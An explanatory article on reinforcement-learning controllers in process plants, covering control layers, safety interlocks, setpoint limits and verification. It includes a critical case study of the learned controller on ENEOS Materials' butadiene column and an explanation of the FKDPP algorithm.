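# Operator Oversight and Setpoint Limits in Reinforcement-Learning Control of Industrial Plants and Buildings

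## How plants are controlled and where a learned controller fits

Process control is the automatic regulation of temperatures, pressures, flows and levels in refineries, chemical plants, power stations and the heating and cooling systems of buildings. Fixed formulas handle most of this regulation and people handle the rest. Since about 2018, a few companies have also used controllers trained by trial and error, through reinforcement learning (RL), to run real equipment: a distillation column in Japan, a gas-treatment unit in Saudi Arabia, coal-fired boilers, data-centre cooling and commercial buildings. The owners relied on operators, limits on what the controller could write, a way back to conventional control, and alarms and interlocks that work separately from the controller, rather than on a proof that it would work as intended. Judging these safeguards requires some knowledge of how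 a plant is put together, and a single vessel of liquid can illustrate most of it.

### A vessel and its control loop

A simple example is an upright tank 3 metres tall with a floor area of 2 square metres. Liquid flows in from another unit at a rate nobody at the tank can control. A pump at the bottom sends it out through a valve at up to 15 cubic metres per hour. The operator wants the level to stay at 2 metres, because a much higher level risks an overflow and a much lower one lets the pump run dry. The level is the measured variable, the 2-metre target is the setpoint (SP), and the valve opening is the manipulated variable (MV), the quantity the controller changes directly.

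The tank obeys a simple balance. With $A$ for the floor area and $h$ for the level,

$$A\,\frac{dh}{dt} = q_{in} - q_{out}.$$

If the inflow steps up from 10 to 12 cubic metres per hour and the valve stays where it was, the level climbs by 1 metre per hour. Something has to open the valve, and in most plants that something is a PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative:

$$u(t) = u_0 + K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}.$$

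Here $u$ is the controller's output (we assume it is the outflow the valve should deliver), $u_0$ is the normal outflow, and $e$ is the error. The error is usually setpoint minus measurement, but opening an outlet valve lowers the level, so engineers reverse the sign, giving $e = h - 2$. The three constants $K$ are gains that an engineer tunes.

If only the proportional term is active, with $K_p$ at 10 cubic metres per hour for each metre of error, the outflow matches the new inflow of 12 cubic metres per hour only when the error is 0.2 metres, so the level settles at 2.2 metres. The integral term removes this remaining error. It keeps growing while the level is above 2 metres, opening the valve further until the level returns to 2 metres. The derivative term depends on how fast the level is changing, so it opens the valve early when the level is rising fast.

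The PID formula contains no model of the tank, which makes it cheap and easy to apply, but its performance depends heavily on tuning. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, note that tuning is hard for complex systems and for ones that change over time. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of plant control systems, adds that PID copes poorly with several outside disturbances at once and with frequent changes of target, and that operators then have to take over by hand.

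If the pressure downstream of the tank drops, the same valve opening passes more liquid, and the level controller makes no correction until the level has moved. The standard solution is to add a flow meter on the outlet and a second, faster controller that holds the flow. The level controller then adjusts the flow controller's setpoint instead of the valve, and the flow controller corrects the valve within seconds. In this arrangement, called a cascade, the setpoint of the inner loop is also the manipulated variable of the outer loop, so a controller that "writes setpoints" may be one or more steps away from the valve.

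### The layers above the loop

A real unit has dozens of loops, and they disturb one another. Advanced process control (APC) is a layer that adjusts many of their setpoints together, usually by model predictive control (MPC). At every step, an MPC program uses a mathematical model to predict how the plant would respond to a series of moves, and searches for the series that best meets its objective within the stated limits. It sends the first move to the PID loops as new setpoints, then repeats the process with new measurements. If a surge of liquid were forecast for three o'clock, the program would lower the tank level beforehand, which a PID loop cannot do.

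Bloor and colleagues see MPC's main advantage as including the plant's limits explicitly in the calculation. Its drawbacks are that it needs a model, and a lot of computing when the plant is strongly nonlinear or the choices are discrete. Yokogawa says APC reduces deviations, which lets a plant run closer to its performance limits, but that it copes poorly with rapid vaporisation, major changes in the composition of materials, and changes in the machinery. Learned controllers are supposed to fill these gaps, though Yokogawa sells such controllers and so has an interest in pointing the gaps out.

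The loops run on the distributed control system (DCS), which consists of the plant's main control computers and operator screens. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the United States' cybersecurity agency, CISA, and eight partner bodies, includes the Purdue model, a conventional map of industrial networks. In this model, sensors and valves are at level 0, local controllers at level 1, the DCS at level 2, and site-wide supervision and data archives at level 3, with the company's business networks above. Most of the machine-learning uses that the guidance lists for the plant levels are prediction, anomaly detection, and advice to operators, which are less ambitious than a learned controller that moves a valve.

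### Alarms, interlocks and the safety instrumented system

All the control described so far exists mainly to make money, as HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, points out in its guidance on control systems for major-hazard sites. In a risk assessment, HSE therefore treats a control system failure as part of how an accident starts, and does not count the control system among the defences, which are separate layers.

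On the tank, the first of them might be an alarm at 2.6 metres. An alarm only alerts the operator, who has to work out what is wrong and act in time. If the operator succeeds, the protective equipment does not have to act. According to HSE, alarms usually serve to reduce the number of demands on the safety systems in this way, without being safety systems themselves.

The next layer is fixed logic. At 2.8 metres a trip shuts the feed valve, whatever the level controller is doing, and keeps it shut until someone resets the trip. Other logic prevents the pump from starting while the level is below, say, 0.4 metres, and allows it to start once the level recovers. HSE calls only the second kind an interlock, because it blocks an action that could begin a hazard, whereas a trip responds to a hazard that has already begun. In wider usage, both are interlocks. Simple interlocks often run on the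 DCS.

Where the consequences are grave enough, the high-level trip is part of a safety instrumented system (SIS), which has its own sensor, logic and shut-off valve and is built to a stated reliability. The international standard IEC 61508 grades that reliability in four safety integrity levels (SIL), of which 4 is the highest. Separation matters as much as the grade, because one fault in a shared part can disable several protections at once. If the controller, alarm and trip all use one level sensor and it sticks at 2.0 metres, the controller has no error to correct, and neither the alarm nor the trip activates as the tank fills. HSE calls such events common mode failures and notes that they can also arise from shared power supplies, instrument air, cable routes and maintenance procedures. It also warns against assuming that a control valve can do the job of a shut-off valve.

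In the same guidance, HSE notes that engineers normally use learning systems to support operators. It advises anyone who uses one for direct process control to treat the application as novel and assess its risks accordingly.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts from four ingredients. The *state* is the information on which a decision rests: for the tank, the level, the inflow, the present valve opening and perhaps a forecast. The *action* is what the controller changes. The *reward* is a number that scores each step, for instance

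$$r_t = -(h_t - 2)^2 - 0.1\,(\Delta v_t)^2,$$

which penalises distance from the target and also, more lightly, movement of the valve $v$. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, typically a neural network, and training consists of adjusting it so as to maximise the expected total

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. (Bloor and colleagues follow the habit of control engineers and minimise a cost, which comes to the same thing.)

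The difficulty is that an action can look good now and turn out badly an hour later. Many algorithms deal with this by estimating the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. The best possible values satisfy the Bellman equation,

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right],$$

in which $s'$ is the state that follows. An algorithm can begin with poor estimates and use this relation to correct them, one observed step at a time, without ever having equations for the tank. Once the estimates are good the policy is simple: take the action with the highest value. Other algorithms adjust the policy directly, and many combine the two approaches. Either way the planning happens during training. An MPC program solves an optimisation problem at every step of operation, while a trained policy usually needs only a quick calculation.

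A working plant is a bad place for this trial and error, because the algorithm can learn the effect of fully closing a valve only by closing it. *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2026) describes the random exploration of early training as a source of unsafe and unpredictable actions, so its method keeps the first phase of training away from the real equipment. Cost is also an obstacle, since a policy may need far more trials than any owner would pay for in spoiled product.

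Developers therefore train the policy in a simulator, so its quality depends on how accurate the simulation is. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, found that all the related work they reviewed had used simulation models for training. They explain why such models are hard to build and maintain: building and validating them takes substantial effort, manufacturers often do not disclose how their local controllers work, and when equipment wears or changes, someone may have to revise the model and train again. A policy that does well in simulation can do noticeably worse on the real plant, a difference engineers call the simulation-to-reality gap.

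Offline RL can avoid the need for a simulator by learning from records of past operation, without trying any actions itself. But if operators have always kept the tank between 1.8 and 2.2 metres, the records contain nothing about a level of 2.7 metres, and the estimates of $Q$ there are guesswork. Choosing the action with the highest estimated value makes this worse, because it tends to select overestimates. Bloor and colleagues describe conservative Q-learning, which counters this by lowering the estimated values of actions that the data do not cover.

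None of this makes the policy respect a limit. Adding a large penalty to the reward doesn't guarantee it either, because training weighs the penalty against what the policy gains by risking a violation. Suppose a trip on high level loses 1,000 points and running the tank fuller than usual earns 2 points a day. If the fuller tank causes one trip in 1,000 days, the average loss is 1 point a day and the average gain is 2, so training favours the fuller tank. A larger penalty can tip the balance the other way, but training still weighs one against the other. More formal methods cap the expected total of violations. Bloor and colleagues object that these too allow individual violations, whereas process plants typically need their limits to hold at every step, during and after training.

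### Three roles for a learned controller

How much this matters depends on where the policy's output goes. Yokogawa distinguishes three possibilities in a release about a distillation column that now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Its classification covers AI in plant control generally and fits RL well.

In advisory mode, the program's most limited role, it suggests setpoints to people. The tank's operator sees a suggestion of 2.3 metres on the screen and decides whether to enter it. Yokogawa claims that this mode eliminates differences in skill between operators.

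The program can also write the setpoint itself, as operators do on loops that are already automatic. The PID controller underneath still moves the valve. Lademann and colleagues describe such an arrangement for a factory's heating network. The policy overrides the supervisory rules, while the local controllers still control pumps, valves and temperatures. If a storage temperature leaves its permitted range, the supervisory rules take over again. Such a return to conventional or manual control is called a fallback.

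In the third role, the program sets the manipulated variable directly. Yokogawa reserves this role for places where neither PID nor APC has worked and operators have been positioning the valves by hand.

If the program freezes just before the tank's inflow rises from 10 to 12 cubic metres per hour, the effect depends on the program's role. In advisory mode, the operator stops receiving suggestions, but the loop keeps controlling the level. If the program was writing setpoints, the loop holds the level at the last one, which may be a poor choice. If it was positioning the valve, nothing responds to the extra inflow, and the level rises from 2 metres to the trip at 2.8 metres in 48 minutes unless a fallback or an operator steps in.

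Engineers use "closed-loop mode" for both roles in which the learned controller acts without case-by-case approval. The term is a little ambiguous, because in control theory any feedback controller closes a loop, even a basic PID controller.

### Limits on the output and proofs about the policy

Whatever the policy's role, an engineer can place a setpoint limit between it and the plant. The limit sets a minimum, a maximum or a maximum rate of change for the values the policy may write. In Japan, the *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021) from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes classify logic that restricts or overwrites a learned component's output as an "external safety mechanism". They distinguish this from interlocks and alarms, which protect the equipment regardless of what the learned component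 does.

A learned-policy guarantee would be a different kind of thing, namely a mathematical proof that the trained policy keeps the plant within stated limits, under stated assumptions. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, give an exact version. Take a model of the plant, a set $\mathcal{X}_0$ of starting states and a set $\mathcal{U}$ of unsafe ones. Compute, step by step, a set that contains every state the plant could reach under the policy $\pi$; the set may be too large, but it must leave nothing out. The policy is certified safe for $H$ steps if

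$$\overline{\text{Reach}}_{\pi,H}(\mathcal{X}_0) \cap \mathcal{U} = \emptyset,$$

and for all time if, with no unsafe state yet in reach, the set for some step contains the whole set for the next. A setpoint limit involves no such calculation. Suppose the tank's setpoint may lie anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5 metres, and that now and then a surge of 18 cubic metres per hour arrives for half an hour. Even with the valve wide open the level then rises by 0.75 metres, so a tank that stands above 2.05 metres when the surge begins will reach the trip at 2.8. A setpoint of 2.3 passes the limit and still leads there. Kresse and colleagues give this as the reason why it is not enough to block actions whose next state is unsafe: the decisive mistake may lie many steps earlier. In the terms of *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the range from 1.5 to 2.5 is a "specified"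 set of actions, which someone simply wrote down, and a safe range would have to be "derived" from the limits on the state of the plant.

The derivation needs a model, and the proof holds only for that model. If wear cuts the pump's capacity from 15 cubic metres per hour to 13, the model no longer matches the tank and the proof no longer applies to it. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) observe in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that most methods assume the dynamics are known or accurately approximated. They find that the mature tools check single decisions, and that the computing needed for proofs over whole trajectories grows very quickly with the size of the problem. Kresse and colleagues demonstrated their method on three simulated driving and docking tasks, whereas a distillation column may have hundreds of state variables, according to Bloor and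 colleagues.

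## The butadiene column at ENEOS Materials

In January 2022 a trained policy took over two valves on a distillation column at a synthetic-rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, and it was still controlling them in 2026. It sets the valve positions directly, with no PID loop underneath to take over if it stops. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022, when JSR sold its elastomers business to ENEOS Corporation and it became ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa, which makes the plant's control system, built the policy. Nearly all the public evidence comes from Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials, and they compare the policy only with operators who worked the valves by hand.

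ENEOS Corporation also runs a different AI system, developed with Preferred Networks, on a butadiene unit at its Kawasaki refinery. *ENEOS and PFN begin continuous operation of AI-based autonomous petrochemical plant system*, published by Asian Downstream Insights, describes that system. The Kawasaki results do not apply to the Yokkaichi column.

### Two valves and a varying supply of heat

Butadiene is a raw material for the rubber in tyres, seals and hoses, and the plant separates it from other hydrocarbons by distillation. Heat at the bottom of a tall column boils part of the liquid mixture. The vapour rises through a stack of trays, meets liquid running down, and becomes richer in the component that boils more easily, while the rest collects at the bottom. At Yokkaichi the substances boil at nearly the same temperature, so the separation is delicate. Swings in the liquid level can spoil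 the product, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated customer story based on interviews with the plant's staff.

The column is heated by waste heat from other processes, which is cheap but intermittent, and by boiler steam, which is dependable but expensive. Kenji Hasegawa, a Yokogawa vice president, describes this arrangement in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* and says that rain and daily temperature swings also change conditions in the column.

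A simplified balance for the liquid at the bottom shows why the heat and the level are hard to manage separately:

$$\rho A\,\frac{dh}{dt} = L - B - \frac{Q_w + Q_s}{\lambda}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the liquid's density, $A$ the floor area and $h$ the level. $L$ is the liquid running down from the trays, $B$ the liquid drawn off at the bottom, $Q_w$ the waste heat, $Q_s$ the heat from steam, and $\lambda$ the heat needed to boil one kilogram, roughly 0.4 megajoules for a hydrocarbon like butadiene. If the supply of waste heat rises by 100 kilowatts and nothing else changes, an extra 900 kilograms an hour boils away and the level falls. Cutting the steam by the same 100 kilowatts restores the balance and saves money, but when the waste heat drops again, the steam has to increase again promptly or the level rises. Some of the extra vapour also condenses higher up and runs back down after a delay.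 The easy way to keep the level steady is to rely on steam and leave some of the waste heat unused.

Operators dealt with this by adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes, or about 35,000 times a year. The 15-minute figure comes from Yoshiro Sakura, a production-technology manager at ENEOS Materials, who spoke at a Yokogawa customer conference in 2026. It appears in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored. The expected labour saving is only about 70 person-days a year, according to METI's *スマート保安事例集*, a casebook of industrial-safety projects that Japan's economy ministry subsidised. With eight-hour days, that is roughly one minute per adjustment, spread over every shift of the day and night.

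A PID loop could hold the level by adjusting the steam, but it could not maximize the use of waste heat, because the amount available keeps changing and there is no fixed target. A second loop on the waste heat would disturb the first, and the delays in the column would make the disturbance hard to correct.

APC is designed for conflicts of this kind, and an MPC program can in principle minimise steam while keeping the level in a band. The plant already used PID and multivariable MPC, according to a case summary from FDMA, Japan's fire and disaster management agency. Staff told Yokogawa that they had tried and failed to automate the two valves with the DCS and APC, which Yokogawa attributes to outside influences such as the weather. Neither company describes the models the plant tried or how they failed. A better model or a more expensive APC project might still have worked, but nobody has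 reported testing either against the learned policy.

### From the simulator to the control room

The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from METI. Keiichiro Kobuchi of Yokogawa had proposed it to Masataka Masutani, who headed production engineering at JSR. The two knew each other from a committee that drew up Japan's guidelines on AI reliability in plants. Because of the pandemic, the teams held weekly meetings online and first met in person at the final debriefing.

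Yokogawa trained the policy on OmegaLand, a plant simulator from one of its subsidiaries, using an algorithm called factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP). Yokogawa says it generated the plant model from design information, while Sakura said the team built the simulator with actual plant data. Both can be true, since engineers commonly build a simulator from design documents and then adjust it to match measurements. Hasegawa reports that training took about 30 trials, which is very few for RL.

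Engineers then ran the policy against a record of past operation to see whether its output was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. They could see which valve positions the policy would have chosen during a past upset, but not how the column would have responded, because the record shows only its response to the operators' valve positions. The check can therefore expose an extreme or erratic policy, but it can't establish that an unusual, plausible move would have worked.

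For the next check, the team used live data and also assessed whether the product was within specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the policy's instructions. According to Sakura, the team sent the policy back for more training whenever its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. Yokogawa built the system, while JSR, as the owner, evaluated safety and considered what protection the plant would need.

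The policy then worked in advisory mode for about six months. It proposed positions for the two valves, and operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. This was the first stage in which the real column responded to the policy's choices. Sakura credited the long review with reducing the risk and helping operators understand and trust the model.

Operators could decline any suggestion that looked odd, however, so the six months tested only moves that an experienced person had found acceptable. The strangest moves may not have been tried until the policy had direct control. Neither company has reported how many suggestions the operators declined, or why, which would have been the most informative result of this stage.

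### The path from the policy to the valve

According to *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025), the policy runs on a separate computer called the Control AI Station, not inside the valve controllers. The station sits at "Level 2.5/3" of the plant's network, just above the DCS. It communicates with the DCS through OPC (Open Platform Communications), a family of standards for exchanging data between industrial software from different suppliers. The article's four writers all work for Yokogawa or its subsidiary KBC.

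For the 2022 test, Yokogawa names the software at each end. The DCS was its own CENTUM VP, and the OPC link was a package called Exaopc. In outline, one cycle of control works like this:

1. Sensors on the column measure levels, temperatures and flows, and CENTUM VP collects the readings.
2. Exaopc passes the readings to the computer that runs the policy.
3. The policy calculates a position for each of the two valves.
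4. The values return over the OPC link to CENTUM VP.
5. CENTUM VP sends them to the valves, as it would send a value typed by an operator.

During the advisory months, a person carried out the fourth step, reading each value before entering it. Moving to closed-loop mode therefore removed that person but changed little in the equipment below the DCS.

Donepudi and colleagues write at one point that the policy handled "setpoint adjustments". This wording is probably loose, because the companies' joint releases, the customer story and Sakura's account of the advisory stage all describe the policy as setting manipulated variables. The article's description of FKDPP as "constantly learning" also seems inconsistent with its own account, in which Yokogawa trains a model on a simulator, delivers it to the site and runs it without retraining. The difference matters for safety because a policy that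 kept learning could start to move the valves in ways engineers had not tested.

The separate computer also adds a possible point of failure. If it freezes or the link drops, the valves stay at their last positions unless other control logic moves them. Yokogawa says the companies planned how to respond to malfunctions of the AI system and set up an organisation to deal with them, but gives no details. Operators used to correct the valves about every 15 minutes, so the column could probably run for about that long without attention under ordinary conditions, and for less time during a sudden disturbance.

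### Limits, interlocks and the operator's stop

In closed-loop mode, the policy worked within rule-based limits, and Sakura told the conference that the AI model was never the only safety barrier. The DCS alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed active, and operators could stop the policy and go back to conventional operation.

Yokogawa mentions interlocks that prevent a start-up unless certain conditions hold, and emergency shut-off and fire-protection equipment that operates alongside CENTUM VP. Plant staff added that the site has "safety instrumentation". But the companies have not said whether an SIS protects this column against a bad valve position, or at what SIL.

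They do not appear to have published the numerical limits either. According to FDMA's summary of the project, the policy's output is confined to a range "corresponding to allowable safety operating specifications", but the summary gives no figures, and Sakura gave none in 2026. Without them, an outsider cannot tell whether the limits kept the valves close to the operators' usual positions or only ruled out settings that could damage equipment. In the interviews, staff described the policy as making valve moves that people would never think of, so the limits evidently left room for unfamiliar behaviour.

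Staff told Yokogawa that they use a model that operates within plus or minus 5% of the target level. This figure describes how closely the policy holds the liquid in the column to its target, not a limit on valve commands. Such a limit might keep a valve between 20% and 60% open, or stop it from moving more than 2% a minute (these numbers are invented). The staff hope to improve the level's stability to about plus or minus 2% and are working on a new model to do so, whereas an engineer can tighten a limit by entering a smaller number.

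It is unclear from the public accounts whether the limits run in the DCS or on the same computer as the policy. If they share a computer, one fault could disable both. Running the limits in the DCS lets it check every value that arrives over the link, even when the station sending them is malfunctioning badly.

If an operator at Yokkaichi stopped the controller, the two valves returned to "normal DCS operation", which meant that people moved them by hand because there was no PID loop underneath. An operator therefore had to be free to take over a task that had needed attention every 15 minutes, possibly during the disturbance that made the stop necessary. In 2022 everyone in the control room had recent practice in operating the valves by hand.

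### Thirty-five days in winter

The policy controlled the column from 17 January to 21 February 2022, for 35 days (840 hours). The companies had set a criterion for success beforehand, which according to Hasegawa was at least 30 days of operation entirely under the AI before a scheduled shutdown. The run ended because annual maintenance was due, not because something failed.

Sakura reported no manual takeover and no off-specification product, and the plant shipped what it made. Yokogawa's own survey found no earlier case of an AI directly changing manipulated variables at a chemical plant, so the companies announced the run as a world first.

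The five-week run is much more convincing as evidence that the policy could do the operators' job than as evidence that it improved on ordinary operation. Hasegawa writes that before the project, the process could make on-specification product cost-effectively most of the time, apart from occasional brief upsets, and he describes the run's quality as equal to average periods of normal operation. If upsets under manual control had occurred at random, once every 60 days on average, the chance of 35 days without one would have been $e^{-35/60}$, or about 56%. The companies have not published the real frequency, so the run without upsets may have been a clear improvement or roughly what the plant could have expected anyway.

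Although nobody reportedly took over from the AI, a member of the plant's staff recalled getting several calls during the run from operators asking whether they could stop it. He put the calls down to mild nerves, since some of the policy's valve moves would not have occurred to the operators themselves. The run continued, so they did not stop it, whatever his answer was.

These calls are probably the most revealing evidence in the case. After about six months of reviewing the policy's suggestions, operators still saw moves that worried them, which fits the concern that advisory mode had screened out the strangest ones. They also asked about stopping the controller before doing so. An operator who thinks a column is in danger should be able to stop the controller first and call afterwards, as the companies' description of the safeguard implies. But the operators were a few weeks into a subsidised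 demonstration with a 30-day target, and a stop would have ended the count. Nobody has reported that anyone discouraged them from stopping it. Still, the 840 hours without a takeover reflect the staff's willingness to leave the policy running as well as the policy's skill.

The same interviews suggest that leaving the policy running was the right decision. The companies have reported no problems, and operators later became comfortable with the policy and picked up ideas from it. One explanation from the staff is that the policy can operate both valves at once, which a person can't do. Coordinated moves might well look odd to someone used to correcting one valve, waiting, and then correcting the other.

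### The following year and the steam saving

The winter run did not test the policy in summer conditions. After the maintenance shutdown, the companies resumed the test and continued it for almost a year, during which outside temperatures varied by about 40°C. Sakura also said that the feedstock's composition changed from day to day. Yokogawa (2023) and ENEOS Materials reported stable levels and good quality throughout, and on 30 March 2023 they announced that the plant would formally adopt the policy.

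Their headline result was a 40% cut in steam use and the associated carbon dioxide emissions, compared with manual control. A footnote in the announcement gives the baseline as the steam "previously used to maintain the liquid level". Some later accounts describe a broader cut. Donepudi and colleagues, for instance, write that steam consumption for the whole column fell by about 40%.

The difference could be large. If a column used 10 tonnes of steam an hour and 4 of those tonnes held the level, a 40% cut in the 4 tonnes would save 1.6 tonnes, or 16% of the total. If all 10 tonnes counted as level-holding steam, the saving would be 4 tonnes. The companies have published neither the tonnage nor the share, so readers can't convert the 40% into an amount of fuel or money. The companies also haven't said which period of manual operation they used for comparison, or whether they corrected for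 production volume, weather and the supply of waste heat. The column would have needed less steam under any controller in a year when neighbouring units gave off more waste heat.

The emissions figure adds no independent support, because the footnote defines it as the carbon dioxide that corresponds to the steam.

Some saving is still plausible. Each kilowatt of waste heat used at the bottom of the column replaces a kilowatt of heat from steam, and a controller that can move both valves together, more often than every 15 minutes, has more chances to use waste heat. Any frequent, coordinated automatic control would have this advantage, however, so a working MPC program might have captured much of the same saving. The comparison with manual control shows what the plant gained by automating the two valves, but not how much of that gain required RL.

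The plant could have made a better comparison without much difficulty by switching between the policy and the operators every week and reporting steam per tonne of product and how much the level varied under each. This would have reduced much of the effect of weather, since both would have run in the same seasons. But it would have interrupted the long continuous run that the companies wanted to demonstrate.

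### One model or two

The companies' accounts conflict over which policy ran during that year. In the customer story, Yokogawa says that a new, more stable version of the model began operating in April 2022, after the shutdown. Yokogawa had revised it using information about the policy's behaviour and data analyses from ENEOS Materials. But the 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that "the same AI control model" could remain in use after the plant was modified during a routine shutdown. In that announcement, Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara Institute of Science and Technology professor whose group developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, praised the model for being usable as it was after maintenance. Donepudi and colleagues repeat the claim in 2025, writing that the policy resumed without retraining.

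The accounts may refer to two different shutdowns, although the 2023 announcement mentions only one, after which the test resumed and continued to the day of the announcement. Staff may instead have restarted the plant briefly on the old policy, confirmed that it still worked, and then installed the new one. Or someone may have regarded a modest revision as the same model. No public document shows which explanation is correct.

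The customer story is more specific, since it gives a month and names the material used in the revision. Yokogawa also has no obvious reason to invent a modification that weakens one of its own selling points. The policy that ran through the summer of 2022 was therefore probably a revised version of the one that completed the 35 days. The claim that a policy kept working after changes to the plant without retraining remains unconfirmed. Donepudi and colleagues do not provide independent support for it, because they come from the same group of companies.

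A revised policy can behave differently in situations that the old one handled well. If Yokogawa replaced the policy in April, the 35-day run provides little direct evidence about the new version, and the advisory months provide even less unless operators reviewed the new version in the same way. The companies have not described how they tested any new version before it took control.

### Routine use

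ENEOS Materials reported on the project to a government-industry council in February 2024. Its *スマート保安官民協議会 高圧ガス保安部会 進捗報告* (2024) dates the introduction of AI control at the butadiene plant to January 2022 and lists it as running continuously in February 2023. The company was also preparing training data for a second AI-control project. At the 2026 conference, Sakura reported more than four years of operation, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, without model-related problems.

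The controller's long use is better evidence that it works than the percentages are. A plant owner loses money when product is off specification, so it has little reason to keep a troublesome controller. The operators can switch this controller off but apparently prefer not to. One staff member said he was 100% confident in it.

Four years of operation provide more limited evidence about rare failures. If failures arrive at random at a constant rate $r$, the chance of seeing none in a time $T$ is $e^{-rT}$, which drops below 5% once $r$ exceeds about $3/T$. At 95% confidence, 35 days without a failure therefore rule out only rates above one every 12 days, and four years without one rule out rates above one every 16 months. This calculation assumes that the policy stayed the same, which the evidence about April 2022 makes doubtful, and that "model-related problems" covers every failure of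 interest. That phrase would leave out a stop caused by the OPC link, for example, or one that the staff attributed to a sensor.

The policy's success may also make manual control a weaker fallback. Operators who joined after 2022 may have little experience of working the two valves by hand, which they must do if they stop the policy. Kansai Electric expressed a similar worry when describing a power-station project in the METI casebook. It still relied on veterans' know-how to deal with accidents, and feared that automating routine work would reduce technical skill. ENEOS Materials staff say they can return to the current model if a new one disappoints. This option doesn't help when the computer or the link has failed.

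The plant's staff would like to use the technique next on polymerisation, the step that turns butadiene into rubber, but expect this to be difficult. Yokogawa has meanwhile moved from single projects to a product with AI functions included as standard. On 19 November 2026 it began selling this version of its control system, CENTUM R7.02, which it announced in *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026).

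## How the FKDPP algorithm learns

Factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP), the algorithm that trained the Yokkaichi policy, began in robotics. A group at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology wanted a robot hand to learn from the small number of trials a physical machine can perform. In 2018, the group and Yokogawa adapted the method to chemical plants. FKDPP's learning rule is dynamic policy programming, with a kernel to handle many sensors and a factorial split to handle many valves.

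### The learning rule

When an algorithm has seen few samples, its value estimates are noisy. A policy that always follows the latest highest estimate can therefore change completely from one round of training to the next. Azar, Gómez and Kappen (2010), in *Dynamic Policy Programming*, discourage this by charging the policy for moving away from a baseline $\bar\pi$, in practice the policy from the previous round. From the reward at each step they subtract

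$$\frac{1}{\eta}\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\bar\pi(a|s)},$$

where $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\eta$ is a positive constant that sets how cheap a change is. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the old policy opened or closed a valve with equal probability, a new one that opens it 60% of the time has a divergence of 0.02, and one that opens it 90% of the time has a divergence of 0.37. A large change has to promise a lot of extra reward to be worth its cost.

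The algorithm doesn't solve this penalised problem from scratch in every round. It keeps a number called an action preference, $\Psi(s,a)$, for each state and action, and updates it with

$$\Psi_{k+1}(s,a) = \Psi_k(s,a) + r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\bar\Psi_k(s')\big] - \bar\Psi_k(s).$$

Here $\bar\Psi_k(s)$ is the average preference in state $s$, weighted by how often the current policy takes each action. The policy itself comes from the preferences:

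$$\pi_k(a|s) = \frac{e^{\eta\Psi_k(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\eta\Psi_k(s,a')}}.$$

FKDPP raises an action's preference if the action's reward plus the discounted average preference in the next state is greater than the average preference in the current state.

Suppose the controller can either open a valve, which earns 1 point, or leave it alone, which earns nothing, and the choice has no later consequences. The gap between the two preferences grows by 1 in every round. Over three rounds, the probability of opening the valve rises from 50% to 73%, 88% and then 95% with $\eta = 1$, but only to 57% with $\eta = 0.1$. Because each round adds to the old preferences instead of replacing them, random errors in different rounds tend to cancel.

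The penalty applies to changes in the policy during training, not to valve movements. A policy that had always swung a valve from shut to fully open could keep doing so without penalty.

### The kernel: many sensors

A table of preferences needs a finite list of states, but sensor readings vary continuously. The usual remedy is to spread bell-shaped functions over the range of every reading and fit the preferences as a weighted sum of them. This quickly becomes unworkable as the number of dimensions grows. *Practical Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Systems with High Dimensional States* (Cui, 2017) gives the example of two joints of one robot finger, which had 12 dimensions of readings and actions. Three functions per dimension would have required $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ functions and a matrix of more than 2 terabytes.

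Cui's kernel version, KDPP, places the functions only where training has produced samples. Writing $x$ for a set of readings together with an action, it estimates the preference as

$$\hat\Psi(x) = \sum_{n} \alpha_n\, k(x,\tilde x_n), \qquad k(x,\tilde x_n) = e^{-\|x-\tilde x_n\|^2/\rho^2}.$$

The kernel $k$ measures how similar $x$ is to a stored sample $\tilde x_n$, and the width $\rho$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. A least-squares fit supplies the weights $\alpha_n$. The algorithm stores a new sample only if the existing ones can't approximate it within a set tolerance, so the amount of computing depends more on the variety of situations met in training than on the number of sensors. The penalty on policy changes also helps, because a policy that changes slowly produces new samples close to the old ones, where the fit is good. Cui used the method to teach a robot hand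 to unscrew a bottle cap, with 32 numbers describing the state and 625 possible actions.

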